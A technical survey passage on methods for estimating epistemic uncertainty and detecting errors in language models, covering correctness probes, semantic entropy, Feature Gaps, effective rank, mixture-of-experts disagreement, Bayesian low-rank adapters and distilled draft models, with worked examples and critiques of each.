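The divergence is zero when the two predictions match, and it grows as p gives less probability to the answers that are likely under p*. If the better-informed model gives probability 1 to a bridge having opened in 1932 and the other model gives that year 0.6, the divergence is −ln 0.6, or 0.511 nats.

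The table compares these labels in three situations, on the assumption that the better-informed model puts its probability on the correct answer or, where there are two valid answers, splits it evenly between them.

| What the model does | Correctness | Semantic entropy | KL divergence from the better-informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same false answer | Incorrect | 0 | Very large |
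| Splits evenly between two valid answers | Correct | 0.693 | 0 |
| Spreads evenly over forty years of birth | Usually incorrect | 3.69 | 3.69 |

None of these labels is the Bayesian quantity, because the mutual information would be zero in every row if all plausible parameter settings behaved the same way. The divergence is closest to the everyday sense of missing knowledge, but it depends on which better-informed model is chosen and cannot detect missing knowledge that both models lack.

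A probe trained on correctness estimates the chance of an error, whatever the cause. If a model has to predict the toss of a fair coin, an ideal probe would give each answer an error probability of 0.5, even though no amount of training text would help the model. The correctness labels also add information from outside the model. If the model often gets dates wrong, the probe can learn to assign a higher error probability to dates, including a date on which all plausible parameter settings agree. This makes the probe more useful for catching errors, but its output still isn't a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

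### Probes on common misconceptions

Cho and colleagues trained probes on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which each have correct and incorrect answers. Across eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, their AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. The probes did far better than P(True) and semantic entropy on these questions, but only tied with both methods on standard question sets.

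This pattern fits the weakness of semantic entropy on errors that a model makes consistently. But Cho and colleagues trained and tested their probes on answers supplied by the dataset, and they leave freely generated answers to future work. Recognising a false answer in the prompt is a different task from predicting whether the model's own answer will be false. Semantic entropy is also poorly suited to the first task, because it gives each question a single value and so cannot rank a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probes' advantage over P(True) is more informative, because P(True) judges individual answers.

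The labels matter, since measures computed from the hidden states without them reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.62. Cho and colleagues also report that probes trained on entropy-based substitutes for labels failed to separate correct from incorrect answers, and they argue that semantic entropy probes inherit the limits of semantic entropy.

A probe might also learn the wording of a dataset's false answers. Cho and colleagues controlled for length and other surface features, but when they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. The direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in one dataset is evidently not a general indicator of truth. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

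### Changes of style, subject and dataset

Two datasets can differ in writing style, subject and how their wrong answers were written, so when a probe fails to transfer between them, the cause is unclear. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these factors. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option. Another language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical notes and casual internet writing.

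For four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, probes trained on the textbook versions had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on new textbook questions.

| What changed between training and test | Mean loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Dataset: MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

A change of style removed about a third of the probes' margin over chance, which was only 0.275 AUROC, so Mishra and colleagues are generous in calling the probes largely robust to style. They also used the test questions to choose the best layer separately for each style. With other ways of choosing the layer, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.160. Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. Training on a mixture of styles recovered an average of 0.061 AUROC on the three styles other than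 textbook prose.

On MedMCQA, the probes came close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. Question format does not explain this. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA items in the MedQA format and kept the answers unchanged, the AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 originally. Specialty and style together could not account for the loss either. Mishra and colleagues suspect, by elimination, that the cause is how the exam's wrong options were written, but they did not test this directly.

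The probes had little advantage over asking the model with P(True), which needed no training labels. P(True)'s AUROC was within 0.01 of the probes' on the two larger models and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the two smaller ones. On the larger models, P(True) also lost less accuracy than the probes when the style changed.

The probes' outputs were also poor probability estimates. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.341. Adjusting the outputs using separate labelled data reduced it to 0.135. For one model, the best cutoff for accepting an answer ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so a cutoff chosen on textbook questions could fail badly on clinical notes. Applying a probe to a new source of questions therefore requires labelled examples from that source.

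### From an ideal model to Feature Gaps

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as a distance from an ideal model, rather than starting from correctness, and then derives a score from hidden states. The experiments concern contextual question answering, where the prompt contains a document and a question.

Let P be the model's distribution over the next token, and let P* be the distribution of a model that has no epistemic uncertainty. Bakman and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into

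−Σ P*(y) ln P(y) = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P).

Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy H(P*) of the ideal distribution P*, and epistemic uncertainty is the model's divergence from P*. By this definition, a model that always gives the same false answer has very high epistemic uncertainty, even if the mutual information is zero. The definition is difficult to apply because P* is unknown.

Bakman and colleagues therefore replace the ideal model with the same language model under the best possible prompt, the one that brings its predictions closest to P* on average. In support, they cite work that treats prompting as a form of fine-tuning, and a theorem that, for any computable function, some Transformer can compute it when given the right prompt. Neither guarantees that a particular trained model has such a prompt. If the model never learned a fact, the prompt would have to contain it. The assumption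 is easier to accept when a document supplies the facts, but the remaining gap then depends mostly on how well the model uses the document and much less on what it has learned about the world.

The next step bounds the divergence. Let h be the model's last hidden state under the ordinary prompt and h* its last hidden state under the ideal prompt. A matrix W, with one row w_y for each token, turns a hidden state into token scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With Z(h) = Σ exp(w_j · h), the log-ratio of the two probabilities for a token is

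ln(P*(y) / P(y)) = w_y · (h* − h) + ln Z(h) − ln Z(h*).

The KL divergence is the average of this over P*. The average of the first term is at most ‖W(h* − h)‖. The difference between the two logarithms has the same limit, because ln Z cannot change by more than the length of the change in the token scores. Since ‖W(h* − h)‖ is at most ‖W‖‖h* − h‖, it follows that

KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ 2‖W‖‖h* − h‖.

The proof is sound, but an upper bound on the divergence may not rank questions in the same order as the divergence itself. Suppose there are only two tokens, whose scores are the two coordinates of the hidden state, so that ‖W‖ = 1. Let h be (0, 0), which makes the tokens equally likely. If h* is (3, 3), the tokens are still equally likely and the divergence is zero, but the bound is 8.5. If h* is (2.2, 0), the ideal probabilities are about 0.9 and 0.1, so the divergence rises to 0.37 nats while the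 bound falls to 4.4. The bound therefore does not justify using the distance between hidden states to compare questions, as Bakman and colleagues do.

The hidden state h* is also unknown. To approximate the distance, Bakman and colleagues write the difference as a sum over directions v_i in the hidden space:

h* − h = Σ (β_i − α_i) v_i.

Here α_i is the strength of a feature in the actual model, and β_i is its strength under the ideal prompt. The decomposition itself is ordinary linear algebra. To interpret the directions, they rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts approximately as directions. Each difference β_i − α_i is then a feature gap. They assume that three features account for most of the distance: reliance on the context, comprehension of the context, and honesty. They chose these features by intuition about where models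 fall short, and no theorem limits how much the omitted directions contribute.

They find each direction by running the model twice on the same answer with contrasting prompts. For reliance, they tell the model to use only the document in one prompt and to use its own knowledge in the other. For comprehension, they compare the ordinary document with a version that has the correct answer added. For honesty, they ask the model to be honest in one prompt and to lie in the other. They then use principal component analysis to find the main direction of the differences between hidden states, and take this direction as the feature vector. A feature's strength for a new answer is the dot product of this vector with the average hidden state over the answer's tokens.

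To estimate the ideal strengths, they assume that β_i = w_i α_i and fit the three weights w_i to the correctness of 256 labelled answers. They also use correctness to choose the layer for each feature. This breaks the link with the bound in two ways. First, if β_i is a fixed multiple of α_i, an answer that doesn't rely on the context at all has no reliance gap, although one would expect its gap to be especially large. Second, the final score is a sum of the three strengths, weighted to best predict errors, so it is no longer a distance but in effect a correctness probe with three carefully chosen inputs.

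Bakman and colleagues evaluate the score mainly with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). They discard answers step by step, starting with the most uncertain, and record how far the accuracy of the remaining answers rises above the original accuracy. The PRR is the sum of these rises divided by the sum for a perfect ordering, which would discard all the wrong answers first. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one, and it can be negative. For example, two wrong answers might have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers might have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The accuracy starts at 0.6 and becomes 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as the four most uncertain answers are discarded in turn. With a perfect ordering, it would become 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. The rises add up to 1.02 for the score and 1.35 for the perfect ordering, so the PRR is about 0.75.

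Feature Gaps had its largest PRR gain with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Its PRR, multiplied by 100, was 66.6, compared with 53.5 for the best other method. The AUROC gain was smaller, at 0.780 against 0.734. In the other eight combinations of model and dataset, its PRR ranged from 5 points above that of the best other method to 17 points below.

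The worst result came from Mistral-7B on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited context window, which 13.3% of the stories exceeded. This explains the result only partly at best, because an ordinary correctness probe on the same model's hidden states scored 53.8, while Feature Gaps scored 38.5.

The chosen directions carry useful information. With Llama-3.1-8B, replacing them with random directions reduced the PRR from 59.7–66.6 to 17.4–34.5. But the best single feature varied by model and dataset, and sometimes beat all three combined. These experiments support Feature Gaps as an error detector when a document is available. They don't compare the score with the divergence that motivated it, or cover factual questions asked without a document, where reliance on context and comprehension of it have no obvious meaning.

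### The effective rank of hidden states

Some measures of hidden states need no labels. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, sample ten answers and take the hidden state of each answer's last token from the middle layer. They place these vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values, which describe how strongly the vectors extend in different directions. After dividing the singular values by their sum to obtain p_1, p_2 and so on, they calculate

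effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and 10 if the ten vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the rescaled singular values are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75. Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of distinct meanings. This is doubtful, because two differently worded answers with the same meaning can easily have hidden states that are not parallel.

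In tests with three models and four question sets, effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of 12 cases, but by small margins. Its average for each model was 0.002 to 0.005 higher than semantic entropy's. It is more practical because it needs no separate model to compare meanings, which reduced the time per question from 11.7 to 9.5 seconds. Like semantic entropy, it can't be expected to catch an error that the model repeats every time.

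Wang and colleagues also looked for a measure that needs only one answer. They computed the effective rank over each group of three consecutive layers and averaged the results to measure how much the hidden state changes across layers. The value was usually close to 1.9 whether or not the answer was correct, and the AUROC was only about 0.57. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues model how hidden states evolve across layers and report that their method consistently separates correct from incorrect answers better than existing ones. Both results could hold, because averaging the change across layers discards most of the detail that a fuller model could use.

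### Does sampling noise hide epistemic uncertainty?

Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the failure of their single-answer measure. They apply the law of total variance to a hidden state h:

Var(h) = E[Var(h | θ)] + Var(E[h | θ]).

"Gradient-Free and Gradient-Based Estimates of Epistemic Uncertainty in Large Language Models" divides the variation in hidden states into two parts. The aleatoric part comes from sampling different tokens from a model with fixed parameters θ. The epistemic part is the variation of the average hidden state across plausible parameter settings. The paper argues that the aleatoric part is much larger and hides the epistemic part in any single answer, because each sampled token adds noise that later computation amplifies, while training leaves only a narrow range of plausible parameters.

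The mathematics supports this less well than it appears to. To show that sampling noise is large, the paper multiplies the variance of the next token's embedding by the squared size of the matrix that describes the embedding's effect on the hidden state. The product equals the true variance of the hidden state only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise it can be too high, so it is not a valid lower bound. For example, noise along a direction that the network ignores would add to the product but have no effect on the hidden state.

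The upper limit on the epistemic part includes the sum of the variances of all parameters. Wang and colleagues assume this sum is small, but it is 70 for a model with 7 billion parameters, each with a variance of only 10⁻⁸. They also assume that most tokens have high entropy, which is often untrue of short factual answers. There is no sampling noise in the earlier example of two models that are certain of different answers.

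Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is heuristic and describes a tendency under certain conditions. They also did not measure the epistemic part, which would require several parameter settings. One measure of change across layers predicts errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57, but this could have many causes.

Even if sampling noise dominates, sampling more answers from the same model would not reveal the epistemic part, because it only improves the estimate of Var(h | θ). Effective rank may still predict errors, for the same reason that semantic entropy does.

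### Disagreement among experts

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which seems to offer something like an ensemble within a single model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that assigns them probabilities and activates only a few for each token. Fonseca and colleagues studied OLMoE, which activates 8 of 64 experts per layer, and a Gemma 4 model, which activates 8 of 128 plus one that is always active.

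They measure agreement among the active experts by the cosine similarity of their output vectors e_i, weighted by the router's probabilities g_i:

similarity = Σ_i Σ_j g_i g_j cos(e_i, e_j).

A low value is supposed to indicate disagreement among the experts. If two experts each have a weight of 0.5, the value is 1 when their outputs point the same way and 0.5 when they are at right angles. The value also depends on the router. If the active experts' probabilities sum to only 0.5, the value cannot exceed 0.25 unless the weights are first rescaled to sum to 1.

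The experts in a layer are only loosely comparable to the members of an ensemble. Each ensemble member learns to answer the whole question, so different predictions mean that the members disagree about the answer. Experts learn together to produce vectors that the model adds up, and these vectors can differ greatly just because the experts handle different parts of the computation. Fonseca and colleagues call their measures empirical proxies for disagreement within the model. The evidence they cite that expert disagreement captures epistemic uncertainty comes from image models.

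Their own results do not show a stable relationship between expert similarity and errors. Used alone to detect hallucinated answers, expert similarity had an average AUROC of 0.397 with OLMoE and 0.717 with Gemma, so the relationship reversed between the two models. The entropy of the router's probabilities also had opposite relationships to errors in the two models, with an AUROC of 0.565 for OLMoE and 0.327 for Gemma. The entropy of expert usage over the whole answer did better, at 0.613 and 0.884.

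A classifier that combined these measures with standard ones from hidden states and attention reached 0.882 with OLMoE and 0.912 with Gemma, compared with 0.866 and 0.901 for the strongest rival methods. Fonseca and colleagues trained the classifier on answers that another language model had marked as hallucinated or supported, so, like a correctness probe, it learned from labels to predict errors.

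## Ensembles, Bayesian fine-tuning and draft models

Measuring disagreement among plausible models directly takes several parameter settings, which usually come from extra training.

### From disagreement to a score

Suppose three models have to choose between 1932 and 1933 as the year a bridge opened, and they give 1932 probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average prediction is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The individual predictions have entropies of 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611 nats, with a mean of 0.536. The mutual information is the difference, 0.137 nats, so about a fifth of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

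Averaging the models' KL divergences from the averaged prediction gives the same result and shows how much each model contributes to the disagreement. The divergences are 0.226, 0 and 0.184 nats, with a mean of 0.137. The second model contributes nothing because its prediction matches the average, even though that prediction is the least certain of the three.

Open-ended answers need an extra step. One option is to run every model on the same answer and compute the mutual information of their next-token predictions at each position. This takes only one pass per model, but the score also includes disagreement about wording. The other option is to sample several answers from each model, group all of them by meaning, and use each model's share of answers in a group as its probability for that meaning.

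Small ensembles tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. With K models, the mutual information cannot exceed ln K. If three models each assign all their probability to a different year of birth, the mutual information is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, whereas forty such models would give 3.69 nats. A small ensemble can also miss a disagreement. If half of the models in the posterior assign probability 1 to answer A and the other half assign probability 1 to answer B, three models drawn at random will all agree a quarter of the time. The estimate averages 0.48 nats over all such draws, while the true value is 0.693 nats.

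### Separately trained models and adapters

A deep ensemble of language models would require pretraining each member separately. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls even storing several full copies of the model prohibitive.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the copies much smaller. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

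W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they contain 65,536 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. In a LoRA ensemble, the user trains several of these adapters with different random seeds and attaches each in turn to the same pretrained model. Each adapter that Zhang and colleagues trained for Llama-3.1-8B has 4.5 million weights, so ten of them add less than 1% to the size of the model. Training ten adapters still takes ten times as much computation as training one.

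Each member of an ensemble is the endpoint of a search for a good fit, and ordinary training does not make these endpoints as spread out as the posterior. If there were a single best setting of the weights and every run found it, the members would agree completely, even when many nearby settings fitted the data almost as well. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) are therefore too generous when they write, in their benchmark of these methods, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, that an ensemble in principle samples weights from the true posterior.

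Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Each training step switches off random units, so training amounts to fitting an approximate posterior. The user switches off random units again at scoring time, and the resulting subnetworks are samples from that posterior.

This interpretation fails for a model trained without dropout, because its predictions may depend on units cancelling one another out. Suppose one unit adds 10 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 8, while the only alternative has a score of 0. The net score of 2 gives the answer a probability of 0.88. Switching off the second unit raises the probability to almost 1, and switching off the first lowers it to almost 0. These predictions disagree because the network relies on both units being present, even if the training data left no doubt about the answer. Training with dropout would have penalised this reliance.

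Users can still apply dropout to a LoRA adapter without changing the pretrained weights, provided they also train the adapter with dropout. Samplawski and colleagues do this with a dropout rate of 10%. Zhang and colleagues refine the idea in DALorRA. The product BA is a sum of simple components, whose number equals the rank, and DALorRA learns a separate probability of keeping each one. For Llama-3.1-8B, this adds only 520 trainable parameters, one for each of the eight components in 65 adapted matrices. Dropping a fixed number of components at random worked less well, and the best number depended on the dataset.

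### A distribution over adapter weights

BLoB, short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, learns how uncertain the adapter's weights are while it trains them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, replace each entry of A with a bell curve that has its own mean M and standard deviation Ω. B remains an ordinary matrix. Training minimises

−E[ln P(D | A, B)] + KL(q(A) ‖ P(A)).

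Here D is the fine-tuning data, q(A) is the learned distribution and E is an average over q(A). P(A) is the prior, a bell curve for each entry centred on zero, the value that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises a distribution that moves away from the prior or becomes very narrow. At each step, the algorithm draws random noise, multiplies it by Ω and adds the result to M. Backpropagation can then compute how the loss depends on M and Ω.

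To see how the width adjusts, suppose that moving one weight by δ from its best value raises the total training loss by cδ²/2, and that the prior has a standard deviation of 1. The objective is then smallest when Ω² = 1/(c + 1). A weight that the data do not constrain has c = 0 and keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. If c is 99, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. As data accumulate, c grows and the sampled settings differ less, as they should if their spread measures epistemic uncertainty. But Wang and colleagues also re-weight the second term during training, so the learned widths depend partly on that re-weighting.

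The distribution covers only the directions in which the adapter can change the weights. If B is a single column with entries 1 and 2, noise in A can move two weights of W by δ and 2δ, but never by 2δ and −δ. If W has 4,096 rows and the adapter has rank 8, each column of W can vary in only 8 of 4,096 directions, and BLoB assigns no uncertainty to the other 4,088.

Wang and colleagues add no noise to B because it starts at zero, and noise in both matrices would make early training very erratic. Among later variants, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both matrices random, whereas *BaLoRA* (2026) adds noise only to A, in an amount that depends on the input.

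Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to the matrix A of a trained adapter. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, use a single noise level σ for all layers. Because B would amplify some directions more than others, they divide the noise in each direction by the corresponding singular value of B. If B's singular values are 2 and 0.5, the noise in A has standard deviations of σ/2 and 2σ, and both become σ after multiplication by B.

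TFB searches for the largest σ that changes the loss on a sample of data by no more than a set tolerance, such as 0.3%. In a timing test, Shi and colleagues used 500 training examples and at most five rounds of search. The search needs only forward passes, whereas the Laplace approximation, which also converts a finished adapter, needs gradients.

Shi and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex around the adapter's weights, the search is equivalent to minimising a version of BLoB's objective in which a factor λ multiplies the KL divergence. Every λ corresponds to some tolerance, but only one λ gives the usual approximation to the posterior, and the proof doesn't show that a tolerance of 0.3% corresponds to it. The user's choice of tolerance therefore partly determines how much the sampled predictions disagree. If the loss rises with the square of the noise, doubling the tolerance doubles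 the noise variance and roughly doubles the variance across the sampled predictions. When the noise is small, changing the tolerance doesn't change how the questions rank, so TFB's scores are easier to defend as a ranking than as amounts of uncertainty.

| Method | Where gradients enter | Forward passes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Full training of every model | One per model |
| LoRA ensemble | Training of every adapter | One per adapter |
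| Dropout in the adapter | Training of one adapter with dropout | One per random mask, usually 10 |
| BLoB | Training of one adapter's means and standard deviations | One per sampled adapter, usually 10 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | Training of the original adapter only | One per sampled adapter, usually 10 |

The passes at scoring time take the most compute. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, BLoB took only 6% longer to train than an ordinary adapter but about ten times as long to run.

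### What an adapter posterior covers

All the adapter methods hold the pretrained weights fixed. Samplawski and colleagues write the prediction for a question x as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) P(Δ | D) dΔ,

where Δ stands for the adapter's weights and D for the fine-tuning data. W₀ is a constant in this formula, so no uncertainty about it can enter the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue more generally that what counts as epistemic depends on the experiments available to reduce it. Here the only available experiment is to collect more fine-tuning data.

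This matters for facts that the model should have learned during pretraining. Suppose the pretraining text contained no reliable information about when a bridge opened, so that half of all possible pretraining runs would favour 1932 over 1933 by a score difference of 4, and the other half would favour 1933 by the same amount. The probability assigned to 1932 would be 0.98 in the first half of the runs and 0.02 in the second. The variance of this probability across runs would be 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25.

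A user has only one of these pretrained models, say one that favours 1932, and fine-tunes it on science questions that never mention bridges. If uncertainty about the adapter gives the score difference a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the probability is only about 0.0001. Ten sampled adapters would almost certainly all favour 1932, so the user would not notice that the model lacks the fact.

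If the pretrained model had given the two years equal probability, the same noise would have produced a variance of about 0.014. Adapter noise can therefore reveal some gaps in pretraining knowledge, but mainly where the model already gives competing answers similar probabilities, which is visible from its output alone. Adding more noise does not help, because the fine-tuning data contain no information about which facts the pretraining text covered. The same shift in scores would affect a well-documented fact with a score difference of 4 as much as a confident guess with the same difference. In practice, well-documented facts may be less sensitive to weight changes than guesses are. Adapter disagreement would then be a useful warning sign, but the posterior does not guarantee this.

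The benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues is consistent with this account but does not test it directly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the answers came almost entirely from pretrained knowledge. The Bayesian methods helped most when the base model had little knowledge of the task and the fine-tuning set was small. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, all the methods gave increasingly similar results as the training set grew, as they should when the data determine the adapter's weights. A direct test of missing facts would require comparing the sampled adapters with several separately pretrained models.

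### Results on question answering

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in elementary science, and also tested it on college chemistry.

| Method | Accuracy, OpenBookQA | Calibration error, OpenBookQA | Calibration error, college chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 87.9% | 9.8% | 32.5% |
| Dropout in the adapter | 87.2% | 9.8% | 30.9% |
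| LoRA ensemble | 87.4% | 8.2% | 18.9% |
| BLoB | 87.7% | 3.4% | 14.8% |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 88.2% | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| DALorRA | 88.2% | 3.1% | 14.6% |

BLoB, TFB and DALorRA reduce overconfidence considerably without losing accuracy. But their calibration error is three to five times as high on college chemistry, which the fine-tuning data did not cover at college level, so the sampled adapters capture only part of the model's epistemic uncertainty.

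Good calibration is also weak evidence that a method measures epistemic uncertainty, because calibration depends on the averaged prediction, which reflects total uncertainty. Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB in calibration on OpenBookQA for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Temperature scaling fits a single number on separate data and uses it to soften the probabilities of one ordinary adapter. Because it uses only one setting of the adapter's parameters, it cannot estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between settings.

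Part of BLoB's improvement also comes from training rather than from disagreement among sampled weights. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the older Llama2-7B on OpenBookQA, an ordinary adapter had a calibration error of 12.6%. BLoB's mean weights reduced it to 8.4% in a single pass, without sampling, and averaging over ten samples reduced it to 3.8%.

There are fewer results for free-form factual answers. Zhang and colleagues, again using Llama-3.1-8B, generated answers to TriviaQA questions with several sampled adapters and took the share of matching answers as the confidence score.

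| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LoRA, which adapts the uncertainty to each input | 62.6% | 10.1% | 0.784 |
| BLoB | 64.4% | 4.5% | 0.819 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 63.5% | 5.5% | 0.807 |
| DALorRA | 66.9% | 5.2% | 0.821 |

The difference in AUROC between BLoB and DALorRA is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also omits repeated sampling from an ordinary adapter, so it does not show how much the posterior adds. Like semantic entropy, the agreement score combines both kinds of uncertainty, because two answers can differ due to random token sampling as well as the choice of adapter.

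One experiment uses mutual information directly, for active learning. In active learning, a model's scores are used to choose which examples people label next, so a good epistemic score should identify the examples that will improve the model most. Samplawski and colleagues began with ten labelled examples of a task that asks which equation matches a plotted curve, and added ten more in each round. They chose the examples with the highest mutual information for the Bayesian methods, and those with the highest entropy for the ordinary adapters. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace then assigned higher probability to the correct answers on test questions than the ordinary adapters did. This is encouraging, but the methods also differed in their training and in how they averaged predictions, so the better choice of examples may explain only part of the gain.

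### Small draft models in place of a large ensemble

In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) replace the members of a large ensemble with small models. The idea comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens that the large target model checks in one pass. Their target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their main drafts were versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the drafts by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. Training uses gradients, but computing the uncertainty scores needs only forward passes.

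The method starts from mutual information in its divergence form, the average of KL(p_θ ‖ p̄) over plausible settings of the large model. It then substitutes the drafts' predictions q_1, …, q_K for the predictions p_θ. If q̄ is the average of the drafts, the result splits into two parts:

mean of KL(q_k ‖ p̄) = mean of KL(q_k ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p̄).

The first term on the right is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mutual information computed among the drafts. The second measures how far the drafts' average prediction is from the large model's averaged prediction. Suppose two drafts give an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and the large model's average is 0.7. The drafts' disagreement is 0.086 nats, their distance from the large model is 0.023 nats, and the score is the sum, 0.109 nats.

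The equation is exact, but its left side equals the large model's epistemic uncertainty only if the drafts vary as the large model's plausible settings do. If every setting of the large model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, its epistemic uncertainty is zero. Drafts that all give 0.5 would still produce a score of 0.51 nats, because the method counts the drafts' uncertainty as the large model's. The score can also be too low. If half of the large model's settings give A a probability of 1 and the other half give B a probability of 1, drafts that all give each answer 0.5 produce a score of zero instead of 0.693 nats.

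Distillation can cause this second error because it teaches drafts to match the average. Park and colleagues report that drafts trained on the same data from different starting points became so similar that their disagreement almost vanished. They therefore trained the drafts on separate portions of the data. The full data contained four answers by the target to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main configuration combined six drafts into three groups, with each group meant to imitate one version of the target.

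The average p̄ also needs an approximation. Park and colleagues trained another model against randomly perturbed copies of the target. The mean of a set of predictions is the prediction with the smallest average KL divergence from them, so once trained, this model approximates p̄ in one pass.

The reference value is the mutual information among three copies of the 8-billion-parameter target, each made by adding random low-rank noise to the target's parameters. The table gives the estimates' root-mean-square error (RMSE) relative to this reference and their Spearman correlation with it.

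| 3-billion-parameter drafts | RMSE | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.3266 | 0.8781 |
| MiniLLM, an existing distillation method | 0.3029 | 0.8994 |
| Same data, different starting points | 0.3166 | 0.9159 |
| Separate portions of the data | 0.2036 | 0.9165 |

Training drafts on separate data reduced the error by 38% compared with drafts that had no distillation, but barely changed the ranking compared with drafts trained on the same data. Smaller drafts, with 1 billion parameters, had an RMSE of 0.4437 and a correlation of 0.8951. Estimates from three perturbations of the large target model had an RMSE of 0.0436 and a correlation of 0.9945.

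These correlations measure agreement with an artificial reference. Park and colleagues call the noisy copies of the target samples from the posterior, but they chose the amount of noise instead of fitting it to training data, so the reference measures how sensitive the target is to random changes in its parameters. The high correlation of undistilled drafts also suggests that part of the agreement comes from the text. Some tokens, such as the second half of a common word, are easy for every model to predict, so predictions for them vary little among the drafts or among the noisy copies.

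Matching the reference more closely did not improve error detection. On GSM8K, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.7839 with distilled drafts and 0.7853 without distillation. It was 0.7823 for TokUR, a method that runs three noisy versions of the large model.

How much computation the method saves depends on the size of the drafts. By Park and colleagues' count, six 3-billion-parameter drafts and one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model take 1.08 times as much computation as TokUR, and using 1-billion-parameter drafts instead reduces this to 0.58 times. They describe the extra computation as negligible because speculative decoding already runs the drafts, but speculative decoding can work with a single draft, whereas their method needs six. The experiments cover only mathematics. On questions of factual recall, small drafts probably lack many facts that the target has learned,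 and the score overstates the target's epistemic uncertainty when they do.

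## The squared gradient norm as an estimate of parameter uncertainty

The squared gradient norm needs only one trained model, whereas ensembles, Bayesian adapters and draft models require several plausible models. The estimate combines the gradient of an answer's probability with an assumption about how far the parameters could plausibly vary.

### Linearising the answer's probability

Let p(θ) be the probability of a particular answer under parameters θ, and let θ* be the parameters that training produced. The gradient g has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which p changes as that parameter moves away from its trained value. For settings close to θ*, a straight-line approximation gives

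p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*).

The last term multiplies each parameter's change by its entry in g and adds up the products. In the variance decomposition, epistemic uncertainty is the variance of p(θ) over the posterior. The constant p(θ*) does not contribute to it, so

Var(p(θ)) ≈ gᵀΣg.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters. Its diagonal entries are the parameters' variances, and its other entries describe how the parameters vary together. Suppose a model has two parameters with variances of 0.04 and 0.01, and g is (0.2, 0.1). If the parameters vary independently, the variance of the answer's probability is 0.2² × 0.04 + 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0017. If one always rises when the other falls, their effects partly cancel and the variance is only 0.0009.

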